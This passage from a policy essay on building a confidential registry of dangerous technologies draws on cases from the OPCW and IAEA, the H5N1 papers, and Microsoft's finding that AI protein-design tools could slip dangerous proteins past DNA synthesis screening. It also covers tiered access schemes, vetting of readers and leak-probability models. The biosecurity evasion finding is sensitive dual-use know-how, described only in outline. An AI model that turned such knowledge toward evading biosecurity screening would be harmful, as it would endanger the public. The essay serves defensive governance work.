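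The inquiry also found that Brendan Whelan, the main author of the draft interim report, had continued to discuss Highly Protected information with staff after he left the OPCW in August 2018. Neither man cooperated with the investigators, who did not find enough evidence to conclude that either had sent the assessment to the website. Access records can show who opened an official file, but not where a copy goes after someone takes it away on a USB drive. The OPCW responded by introducing compulsory training, requiring staff to declare each year that they understood their duties, and reviewing its rules.

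*OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020) complains that the inquiry avoided the main question by dealing with confidentiality and not with what the leaked documents said. In its *Note Verbal* (2020), the Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW submitted formal questions about the inquiry and asked for public answers.

The inspectors themselves objected to how the OPCW had reached its conclusion. Henderson told a UN meeting that members of the mission had serious misgivings in July 2018 about whether a chemical attack had taken place (United Nations, 2020). He also complained that the final report did not make clear what new evidence had changed the conclusion. Whelan (2026) writes that the report left out the opinion of German toxicologists who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. When he tried to raise this through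 former colleagues, the Director-General's office told them not to engage with him. Whelan learned of that instruction years later, when the OPCW submitted the correspondence in a legal case.

The OPCW replied that the two men had seen only part of the evidence. Most of the analysis took place in the last seven months of the investigation, after Henderson had stopped helping the mission and Whelan had handed over his work. Three outside experts studied the cylinders separately with different methods and, according to Al-Bab, reached the same conclusions. The OPCW also noted that Whelan had agreed in writing to the published interim report.

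In the legal case, Whelan appealed to the ILO's tribunal against the OPCW's lifetime ban on his working there again. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) reports that the judges accepted his complaint about due process and awarded him 20,000 of the 350,000 euros he had first sought. Whelan writes that they also ordered the OPCW to reverse the ban. The ruling concerned disciplinary procedure and did not decide what had happened in Douma. The OPCW's conclusion is better supported than Henderson's, because it rests on more evidence and on three separate expert analyses. But the OPCW did not publish the experts' names or full reports, so outsiders had to take much of this on trust.

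A registry's custodian would face similar disagreements, probably more often, because it would deal with technologies that do not exist yet. At the OPCW, the same person had the final word on who needed to know, ordered the inquiry and imposed the sanctions, while one of the suspects was challenging an OPCW report. A registry should separate these powers. It should also let a worried insider take a complaint to someone outside the management who already has permission to read the entry. This would remove one motive for leaking, though it would not stop every leak.

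### Breaches by member states

States can break confidentiality too, and they are harder to punish. Al-Bab describes how four Russian intelligence agents tried to break into the OPCW's wifi network from a neighbouring car park in April 2018. A day later, Russia's foreign minister quoted from a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in England. The report mentioned a second chemical, which the minister presented as the real poison. The OPCW then had to explain publicly that the chemical came from a control sample used to test the laboratory. A partial leak of a secret file can mislead people, and the custodian may have to reveal more of the file to correct them.

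Al-Bab also compares Henderson's assessment with a letter that Russia sent to the OPCW 17 days before the assessment appeared online. Several sentences in the two documents make the same points in nearly the same order, which suggests that Russia already had a copy but does not show who supplied it. OPCW policy requires a state that appears responsible for a breach to help resolve it and to take legal action itself. The Director-General can also raise the breach with the Executive Council, where Russia had a seat at the time.

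### The delay over Novichok agents

The poison used against Skripal was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed in secret. A Russian chemist who had worked on the programme revealed its existence in 1992. The convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what states must routinely declare and what inspectors routinely check. Members did not add Novichok-type agents to the schedules until November 2019, 27 years after the disclosure and 20 months after the Skripal attack. The change took effect in June 2020.

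The convention already banned the agents as weapons, because it bans any toxic chemical used that way. But its special rules for scheduled chemicals did not cover them. As late as 2013, the OPCW's scientific advisers said they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed or what their properties were.

When a chemical is added to a public schedule, potential attackers also learn that it is worth studying. A closed registry could have avoided this problem by giving selected laboratories and doctors the information they needed before any public listing. The registry would have worked only if someone with reliable knowledge had been willing to share it. Its custodian would also have needed the power to open an entry on incomplete evidence, without waiting for the member states to agree.

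### What the IAEA shares and what it keeps secret

The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, give it detailed information about nuclear sites. Under the rules in IAEA (2026), it must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Staff may disclose confidential information only to the Director General and to colleagues the Director General has authorised because they need it for their safeguards duties. The agency's standard agreement with most states also allows it to give specific information to its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, when the agency's work requires this.

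States keep some control over what inspectors can see. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Access by representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency* requires a nuclear site to show relevant classified material to an IAEA visitor, but only after the Commission has authorised it in writing.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes its safeguards conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that the agency could draw a conclusion for 175 of 190 states that year. The other 15, which have little or no nuclear material, still used an old form of agreement that gives the agency too little information. The agency also publishes how many states have safeguards agreements in force (IAEA, 2025). A registry could likewise publish how many entries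 it holds, how many it has reviewed and how many reviews are overdue, without naming any hazard.

Some of the IAEA's restricted papers have reached the public. A blog on arms control law has posted the agency's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which is marked for restricted distribution and official use only, and IAEA (2019), a report to the board on safeguards in 2018. The agency prepared both papers for governments, so the copies may not have come from its staff. In November 2012, the agency confirmed that hackers had stolen experts' contact details from an old server. Inspectors' detailed site records are not known to have been lost in any of these cases, but undetected thefts would not appear in the public record.

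The IAEA's worst failure was to miss Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, as became clear in the early 1990s. For many years, the agency had mainly checked the nuclear material and facilities that states declared, and IAEA (2013) acknowledges that this approach did not detect the programme. The board then asked the agency to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct.

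### What a registry could copy

Both organisations mostly guard information that states declare under a treaty about existing activities. A registry would mostly hold ideas that no state has declared, many of them from individual scientists, so some of the OPCW's central rules would not work for it.

The OPCW can ask the state that supplied information how secret it should be and whether to release it. A dangerous idea has no comparable owner, because several people may have thought of it and everyone it threatens has an interest in what happens to it. The registry's custodian would therefore have to decide how secret each entry should be and let someone independent challenge that decision. It should also set a fixed date to review each entry's secrecy, instead of adopting the OPCW's indefinite secrecy.

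States have a reason to make declarations to the OPCW and the IAEA, because they want their rivals to do the same, and inspectors can check some of what they declare. A government that discovers a new way to cause a catastrophe has much less reason to report it, and inspectors can't find out which ideas its scientists have had. A registry that waited for governments to report hazards would repeat the IAEA's mistake in Iraq, where it relied too heavily on what the government declared. The registry would therefore need its own researchers to search for hazards, and a safe way for individuals to report them.

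A leaked entry on a catastrophic technology could also do much more damage than a leaked production method, because it may put people in every country at risk rather than lose one company money. Disciplining the person responsible does not make the information secret again. Limiting what the custodian holds therefore matters more than good procedures for investigating breaches.

The OPCW's practice of leaving sensitive plans at the inspected facility suggests a way to divide the registry. The government or institution where an idea arose could keep the full entry, while an international body or foundation held a pointer to it and checked that reviews took place. Someone who broke into the central office would get only the pointers, and member states could not demand full entries that the office did not have. The pointers would still need strong protection.

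Divided custody also has drawbacks. A government could use an entry to develop a weapon or refuse to show it to foreign experts who need it for defence. A university might guard its entries badly. People without an institution would need somewhere to send their ideas, and a foundation with an endowment would probably suit them best. Other countries could reasonably object that they had no say over a danger that might kill their citizens. Even so, dividing custody seems safer than giving one international organisation the full collection, particularly if every member state could ask to read it. The custodian could keep full entries only where a defence depends on the details and the holder has shown it can protect them, and a pointer for everything else.

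## Sorting entries into tiers and admitting readers

A custodian that holds full entries has to decide who can read them and how much each reader sees. In 2011 the US government tried to improvise a system for controlling access to two scientific papers. It knew roughly what to hide and who should see it, but it had nobody to run the system and gave up within months.

### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people and does not pass easily between them, but by February 2013 it had killed 364 of the 615 people with confirmed infections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. In 2011 two teams with US government funding separately made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted its paper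 to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its to *Science*. The agency that funded the work did not know how sensitive the results were until the teams submitted their papers.

The government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could only give advice. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Selected researchers and health officials would receive the full versions. The editors agreed to consider this, but only if the people who monitor and study flu around the world could get the missing details (NSABB, *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research*, 2012).

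No system existed for giving them those details. The board's chair, Paul Keim, said that deciding how to distribute sensitive information was "not our job" and suggested that the health department might do it, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. John Steinbruner, who led the Maryland proposal, said his group had told the board years earlier that the government would need such a system, to no effect.

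When the board met again in March 2012, officials told it that they were still looking for a mechanism. By then the members had received revised manuscripts, new data on the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing. One of the authors had clarified that ferrets did not die when they caught the altered virus through the air. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further revision.

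NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains why the board split over publishing Fouchier's paper. The majority thought nobody could misuse the paper in the near term, that it might help people who track the virus in animals, and that withholding it could damage international cooperation on flu. The minority thought the paper was immediately useful to an attacker, and that flu surveillance was too weak to benefit from it soon. One of the six dissenters also called the board's review process flawed. Both sides saw a critical need for a way to share sensitive findings with selected people.

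The board did not explain how much weight it gave each consideration, so it is unclear whether a working access system would have changed the vote. But without one, members who favoured restricted access had to choose between publishing Fouchier's results and withholding them from people who might use them for defence.

### Why the government could not build an access system in time

Since 1985, US policy has been to keep fundamental research open and to classify it in the rare cases where security requires secrecy. That left no established procedure for sharing unclassified results with a limited group. The health department had no authority over journals, and an earlier attempt to persuade a journal not to publish a paper had failed. After the dispute, *Nature*'s editors decided not to consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers in future. The editors of *Science*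 supported an international access system.

US export law makes partial secrecy risky for universities. Fundamental research is exempt from export controls, but a project loses the exemption if the government can review its results for security reasons before publication. If the controls cover the subject, telling a foreign colleague in the same laboratory about the results then counts as an export and may require a licence. Breaking the rules can lead to fines or prison. Some universities refuse any federal grant that requires this kind of review.

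Restricting the papers also created a diplomatic problem, because a country that had supplied virus samples but could not see the results might stop supplying them. Flu researchers depend on samples from the countries where outbreaks occur, and an international agreement links access to those samples with sharing the benefits of the research. Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 recommended publishing both papers in full.

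Officials would also have had to decide who would store the restricted details, how to judge applicants for years to come, and how to punish a reader who passed the details on. The Congressional Research Service thought enough federal money might overcome these obstacles, since the government already vetted scientists who wanted to handle certain dangerous pathogens. But the government had only a few months, and the health department concluded that restricted access was not feasible for these two papers.

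A registry's custodian can settle many questions about access before the first entry arrives. Contributors can accept the access rules when they submit an idea, lawyers can work out which foreign readers need a licence, and countries that supply data can nominate readers in advance.

### The arrangement at IBBIS

In late 2023, Microsoft researchers found that AI protein-design software could disguise dangerous proteins from the systems that DNA synthesis companies use to screen orders. They treated the weakness as a zero-day, the software security term for a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they spent ten months working confidentially with companies and other organisations on fixes, and delayed public disclosure until the fixes were widely used.

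Deciding what to publish took longer than the technical work. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Bruce Wittmann, who built the test, recalled that the major screening systems had a first fix within two weeks. The team wrote its paper within a month and expanded it within two. It then spent one and a half to two years deciding how to release the information. Some experts advised the team never to share such details, while others argued that nobody could build defences without them. The team left sensitive details out of the manuscript it submitted to *Science*, but the reviewers asked for some of them.

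The team decided what to release by asking how much each item would help an attacker who could already download the same free software. This let it publish a lot of material that it had left out of its first public version. It sorted the rest into three tiers: the altered designs, the designs with a record of which ones the screening had caught, and the code that produced the designs. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025 (full details are on *The Paraphrase Project* web page). Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access as a way to manage an information hazard.

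The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) holds the restricted material. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, said the team had asked what should rule applicants out rather than what should qualify them. Most people at a recognisable institution, or with a good explanation for not having one, should get access if they have a reason to want it. Rejected applicants receive a list of the reasons and can dispute them.

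Approved readers sign an agreement that bars them from disclosing the material. The scheme also allows the material to be declassified when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the scheme running permanently, modelled on the funding for a Stanford University study of AI, which lasts as long as the university exists.

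Both of Microsoft's accounts date from the launch and come from people who helped design the scheme. Neither account gives figures for requests received, granted or refused, and IBBIS does not appear to have published any since. The arrangement got a sensitive paper through peer review and into print, but it is still unknown whether it admits the right readers.

It also had advantages that the government lacked in 2012. The authors wanted the restrictions, so nobody had to impose them, and no foreign country had supplied samples for the work. Most importantly, companies had already installed fixes when the paper came out. Many entries in a registry of future dangers would have no fix, so admitting the wrong reader could do much more damage.

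### Restricting data: the Biosecurity Data Levels

Two proposals from early 2026 would extend tiered access well beyond a single study. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposed tiers for the data that developers use to train AI models in biology. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), written by an overlapping group, described the tiers and the institutions that would run them.

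The case for controlling data is that computing power and programming skill are widely available, while new laboratory data on viruses is expensive and takes expertise to produce. Some evidence suggests that the data matters. When developers left viruses out of the training data for two large biological models, the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Some of the same researchers later trained one of these models on viruses that infect people, and its predictions about such viruses improved.

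| Level | What the data could teach an AI model | Main access condition |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that threaten animals reach new hosts, survive outside them or escape detection | Verified identity and a physical security key |
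| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the particular use |
| BDL-4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Advance screening of users and the closest monitoring |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England and the United States already analyse patient records this way, though they don't train large AI models this way.

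An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private laboratories as well as publicly funded ones. A scientist would classify a project before collecting any data, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues designed these protections partly because committees that control access to genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide. Scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary or seem meant to block unpopular research, and appeals are difficult or impossible.

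The levels would cover only newly created data, and the restrictions would lift for a pathogen causing a significant outbreak. A blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), discusses how the scheme would have worked at the start of that pandemic. The exemption helps only after someone has recognised the outbreak as significant, but scientists most need to exchange data in the first days. A registry would need a similar emergency rule, with a named person on call who can open an entry within hours.

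Bloomfield and colleagues describe their levels as hypotheses to test. They assume that detailed measurements of what viruses do are especially useful for building dangerous models. But some models already predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone. If such models keep improving, the material in the lower levels will be more dangerous than Bloomfield and colleagues assume.

### Restricting tools: the NTI framework

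The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which sorts the tools themselves into four risk levels. The framework draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 more people and a workshop. A tool's level depends mainly on how much it could help someone cause harm, but it may be higher if the tool was trained on new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms.

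The checks on users depend on the form of access as well as the risk. Someone who downloads a complete model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can never get it back. Hosted access, where users send requests to a model on the developer's computers, needs lighter checks because the developer can watch for unusual activity and refuse requests.

| Risk level of the tool | Who can download it | Who can use it on the developer's computers |
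|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

An institutional email address may be enough to show that a user is legitimate. A user who must also show a reason for access might join a video call or present government identification, and point to publications or a relevant employer. For a specific project, the developer can ask for funding documents or contact one of the user's colleagues who knows the plans.

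Developers, or the platforms that host their tools, would make these decisions voluntarily. NTI plans to work with partners on a platform to show how managed access works in practice. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, is building managed access into its pandemic-preparedness system and is considering an AI agent that would monitor the system for biosecurity risks.

### What each scheme would cost researchers

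| | IBBIS arrangement | Biosecurity Data Levels | NTI framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Sensitive data and code from one study | New data about viruses | AI tools for biology |
| Who decides | An expert committee at IBBIS | The scientist, then a committee, under rules from a national board | The developer or hosting platform |
| Cost to users | An application and a non-disclosure agreement | Waiting for approval and, at high levels, working inside a secure system | Proving who they are and, for riskier tools, why they need access |
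| Cost to those who share | Time spent sorting the material | Classifying data before collecting it | Hosting, legal advice and staff to check users |

Small laboratories would find it hardest to afford sharing. Carter and Butchello found that large US national laboratories were confident they could host models and verify users, while smaller organisations worried about computing and legal fees. One unnamed small organisation in their study, with a project much like the one at IBBIS, expected to spend staff time on each applicant and might also need lawyers to check export controls. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared secure system for the data levels, with user fees covering part of its running costs.

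Restricting access can also hurt scientists' careers. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), written by an academic who sits on promotion committees, says that such committees took years to give credit for open software and that most would still not count a restricted release as a meaningful contribution. The problem is worse for a registry, because a scientist who writes a restricted entry may be unable to tell an employer what it is about. The custodian could at least confirm in a letter that the scientist did substantial work and that other experts reviewed it.

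The data levels are the better model for deciding who has authority in a registry, because they include deadlines, appeals and reviewers who do not fund the work. The NTI framework is more useful for deciding what form access should take. A custodian can require lighter checks for reading an entry in a supervised room than for receiving a copy.

### Sorting a registry's entries

There is no standard number of tiers. Besides the schemes with three, four and five, *Tiered Access to Research Data for Secondary Analysis* (Marcotte, Rush and Ogden-Schuette, 2023) describes one with seven for data about people. Each extra tier lets the custodian match the conditions more closely to the hazard, but it creates another boundary to argue over. A tier is useful only if its readers face different checks or see the material differently. Three tiers should be enough for a small registry.

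Eight months after its vote on the bird flu papers, NSABB listed four features of a finding that may justify restricting it:

- It produces a more transmissible or more harmful virus that could do substantial damage.
- The damage could happen in the near term.
- Countermeasures are missing, scarce or weak.
- Misuse would take little further information and only skills and materials that are easy to obtain.

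The board left open whether all four had to be present and noted that one of them could be decisive. It acknowledged that such assessments are subjective, citing its own 12-to-6 split as an example.

Most of this list would work for other technologies, but the timing feature is a poor basis for choosing a tier in a registry of future dangers. It would give little protection to the entry for a weapon that nobody could build for 15 years, and a thief could keep that entry until it became useful. The custodian should use the expected date to decide how soon to review the entry and base the tier on the other three features. When a countermeasure becomes widely available, the entry can move down a tier.

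The invented flaw in a door lock shows how one entry could span all three tiers:

| Tier | What the reader learns | Who can read it | How they read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One model of lock has a security flaw | Verified staff of lock companies and crime-prevention bodies | A short note |
| 2 | Which part needs replacing | People with a task that involves that lock | On the custodian's secure system, with no downloads |
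| 3 | How the flaw works and what a burglar would still need | Named engineers who are designing the new part | In a supervised room, with no copies |

Most defenders would never need tier 3. A locksmith can replace the part without knowing how a burglar would exploit the old one.

### Admitting a reader

Suppose an engineer at the company that makes the lock asks to read the entry. The custodian first confirms who she is by checking her identification and calling her employer on a number it found independently. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a three-tier vetting system for users of biological AI tools that borrows from banks' checks against money laundering. They argue that filtering the tools' output works badly because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological design will do.

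Each approval should cover only one person. At FaceBase, a research data store, approval of a lead scientist extends to the staff and trainees they supervise, according to FaceBase's *Access Standards Required Credentials for Controlled Access*. In a registry, that rule would admit people the custodian had never checked. O'Neil and Deacy explain in *Getting & Managing Data Access* that N3C, a US store of health records from millions of patients, requires an application for each project and each person.

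The engineer then has to describe her task specifically enough for the custodian to see what she needs and when she will stop needing it, as in "designing a replacement for the faulty part by June". "Research on locks" is too vague, because it would justify reading everything. A colleague who knows the project should confirm her description.

The custodian starts the reader at the lowest tier that could be enough and moves her up only if she can explain what is missing. If tier 2 identifies which part fails but not how, she has a good reason to ask for tier 3. Her agreement should forbid her to pass on the material and state whether she can enter any of it into an AI system. Two of N3C's rules are also worth copying. Its staff review results before users can export them, and users agree to report a leak within two business days.

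Her access ends when the task does, or after six months if that comes first. To renew it, she has to show that she still has the same job and needs the entry. The custodian should also ask her employer to report immediately if she leaves. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest monitoring for warning signs such as a suspicious download in the week before someone leaves an institution.

If the custodian refuses her, she should get written reasons and a decision on any appeal by a fixed date. The appeal reviewer should have permission to read the entry and should have had no part in the refusal. The reasons need careful wording, because a letter explaining that her project would reveal a flaw in a particular lock discloses that the flaw exists. The letter can describe problems with her application, such as an employer who could not confirm the project, while the reviewer sees the full file.

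### Admitting too many readers or too few

Every check turns away some honest people and admits some malicious ones. Suppose 1,000 honest people and five malicious ones apply to a registry. A check that refuses 10 per cent of the honest applicants and 80 per cent of the malicious ones would admit 900 honest readers and one malicious one. If a second check were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would cut the expected number of malicious readers to 0.2 but turn away another 90 honest people.

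In practice, the second check would probably help less than that. A dishonest applicant with a real job at a respected university is likely to pass both checks, because they rely on similar evidence.

Appeals reduce the harm to honest applicants. If 80 of the 100 honest people refused by the first check won their appeals, along with one in ten of the dishonest people it refused, the registry would have 980 honest readers and an average of 1.4 dangerous ones. That may be worthwhile for tier 1, but it would be reckless for tier 3 of an entry about a possible catastrophe.

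A need-to-know rule should still exclude most honest applicants, because they have no task that requires the entry. Broad eligibility rules undermine this, because if every professor in a field qualifies, the number of readers depends on the size of the field rather than the amount of work to be done.

Strict rules about institutions cause the opposite problem. FITBIR's *Data Access Request* (2024), the form for a US database of brain injury research, is for researchers at organisations with an approved assurance from a US health office, so an independent expert may not qualify. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. People there may be the first to face a new hazard, and a registry that refuses them could prevent a defence from being built where it is most needed. Carter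 and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to make the judgment instead of an automated check.

Some qualified people will never apply. One interviewee pointed out that scientists may hesitate to identify themselves if they fear their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. A custodian can reduce these fears by keeping applications confidential and promising not to share them with funding agencies.

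A custodian will probably refuse too many people over time, because its staff can be blamed for approving a reader who leaks an entry, while nobody may ever know if they refused someone who would have found a defence. The custodian should publish how many people apply, how many it refuses, how long decisions take and how many appeals succeed, broken down by region and type of institution where the numbers are large enough not to identify anyone. It can also ask outside reviewers to reassess a random sample of refusals each year.

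## Estimating and limiting leaks

The break-even calculation for recording a hazard assumed that a full entry had a 5 per cent chance of leaking. A custodian needs a better estimate of that chance and ways to reduce it. Entries can leak in four ways: an insider discloses them deliberately, an insider misuses them for profit or an attack, an outsider steals them, or someone exposes them by accident.

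### How secrets have got out

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists classified files about its surveillance programmes. The House Intelligence Committee's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) says he removed more than 1.5 million documents. It also says the government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on limiting the damage and would eventually spend billions. The full damage is unknown, partly because the intelligence agencies assessed only a small share of the files.

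According to the committee's full review, which Atkinson (2016) reposted as *Congressional Snowden Report*, the mass copying began on 12 July 2012. Snowden's employer reported him to NSA security nearly 11 months later, on 5 June 2013, the day the first story appeared. The committee did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, and The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) disputes its account. But Pentagon auditors give similar dates, from August 2012 to May 2013.

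The best-known case of suspected insider misuse is the 2001 anthrax attack, in which mailed spores killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, after concluding that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, had acted alone. The FBI had spent 600,000 hours on the investigation. Ivins had died of an overdose in July 2008, so no court tested the evidence against him.

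Scientists later questioned part of that evidence, the shared genetic mutations that the FBI had used to link the spores to a flask in Ivins's laboratory. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the results were consistent with the link but did not prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen independently elsewhere. PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* says that an FBI team recommended experiments in 2007 to check whether the mutations were unique to the flask, but nobody did them.

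GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) found that the genetic tests were generally sound, but that the FBI had no common framework for them and one contractor had skipped a key check. One test had a false negative rate of 43 per cent, according to Scientific American's *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed*. These criticisms weaken the scientific case against Ivins but do not clear him. The Council did not review the rest of the criminal evidence and took no view on his guilt. A custodian could find it even harder to trace a misused entry, because an idea carries no genetic markers.

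A more recent case is clearer because the culprit confessed. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a company that finds software flaws and builds tools to exploit them. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says he sold parts of these tools to a Russian broker. He took eight components over three years and cost the company $35 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*. Lawfare adds that the company reportedly investigated a possible leak and that another employee lost their job in early 2025. Williams's seniority is a good reason to apply need-to-know rules to managers as strictly as to everyone else.

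The Shadow Brokers, a group whose members remain unidentified, began publishing stolen NSA hacking tools in August 2016. Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, argues that someone, probably a state, took the files about three years before their release made the theft public. His account is an inference, and an insider may have been involved.

In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA had warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March, according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*. But many computers still lacked the fix on 12 May, when the WannaCry attack began to spread. It reached at least 150 countries, Fortune (2017) reported. The NotPetya attack followed in June, and Packt's *Pandora's box busts open* puts the losses from the two attacks in the billions of dollars. An outsider also adapted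 another of the stolen tools to work on newer software, according to De Tomas Colatin's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*.

The NSA's warning gave users two months to protect themselves before WannaCry. To allow similar warnings, a custodian should decide in advance whom to tell if a given entry leaks. For many catastrophic technologies, however, no fix would be ready to send out.

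Accidental leaks can be harder to recognise. The USB drive in the OPCW's Douma case may be an example, if the inspector really believed it held only public material. The number of secret files on it and the harm from exposing them are not public.

### The Grimes model

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) proposed a simple way to estimate how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes developed it to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, but the same mathematics applies to a registry's readers.

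In his model, each person has the same small chance *p* of leaking in any year, whether on purpose or by accident, and one leak exposes the secret. If *N* people act independently, the chance that at least one leaks in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to *Np* when *Np* is small. If leaks occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in *t* years is about 1 − exp(−*Npt*).

To estimate *p*, Grimes worked backwards from three exposed secrets: PRISM, one of the surveillance programmes that Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left African-American men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic methods. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was, which makes *p* at least roughly 0.69 / (*Nt*).

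| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* | Chance of a leak with 200 readers over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 | 2.4% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 | 2.5% |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 | 77% |

The last column applies each rate to an imaginary registry. At a rounded rate of 0.000004, *Npt* is 200 × 0.000004 × 30, or 0.024, and the chance of a leak is about 2.4 per cent. At 0.0001, still well below the FBI figure, *Npt* is 0.6 and the chance is about 45 per cent. To keep the chance below 5 per cent over 30 years, the registry could have about 427 readers at the lower rate but only 17 at the higher one.

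### Why nobody knows the leak rate

The headcounts are the weakest part of these estimates. For PRISM, Grimes deliberately used the NSA's entire staff, because a larger group gives a lower leak rate and he wanted to be generous to the conspiracy theorists. That low rate is dangerously optimistic for planning a registry. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, suggests that the number of people who knew could have been in the hundreds or even tens. If 300 people knew, *p* would be about 0.0004, and a registry with 200 readers would have a 91 per cent chance of a leak over 30 years.

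Selection bias pushes the estimate the other way. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) objects that all three secrets were exposed, and that nobody can count the secrets people have kept. Grimes acknowledges the possible bias but thinks his other cautious choices outweigh it. However, his cases also exclude leaks that never became public. A reader who quietly sells an entry to a foreign government does at least as much harm as one who publishes it, because defenders don't know they need to react.

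The three cases also differ from one another and from a registry. Hagen points out that the Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, so the study was hardly secret. All three leakers were exposing what they saw as wrongdoing. Readers of a well-run registry would have less reason to leak, though a few might think the public has a right to know about a catastrophic danger.

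Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the three leakers were not conspirators themselves, and replies that they still worked inside the institutions concerned. For a registry, *N* should therefore count everyone who could get at the entries, including computer administrators and security staff as well as the approved readers.

The formula in the original paper was also wrong for groups whose size changes over time. A reader called nmrqip (2016) pointed this out three days after publication, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Grimes fixed the error in a *Correction* (2016) by adding up the risk year by year. His results for groups of constant size still stand.

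The corrected version matters for a registry because former readers remember what they read. Suppose 200 people have access at any time and the custodian replaces all of them every five years. Over 30 years, 1,200 people read the entries. Counting the years after their access ends, they have 21,000 person-years in which they could leak, compared with 6,000 if the same 200 people stay throughout. If former readers leak at the same rate as current ones, the chance of a leak at the higher rate rises from 45 to 88 per cent. Ending access promptly still limits what each person learns, but when a task continues, keeping a trusted reader is usually safer than bringing in a new one.

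Theft by outsiders needs a separate estimate, because the model covers only leaks from within. If hackers had a 1 per cent chance of stealing the store each year (an invented figure), the chance of a theft within 30 years would be 26 per cent, no matter how few readers the registry had.

### What compartments do

Dividing the registry into compartments makes each leak smaller, though not rarer. Suppose the registry holds 100 entries and *p* is 0.0001. If all 200 readers can open everything, there is a 45 per cent chance of losing all 100 entries over 30 years, so the average loss is 45 entries.

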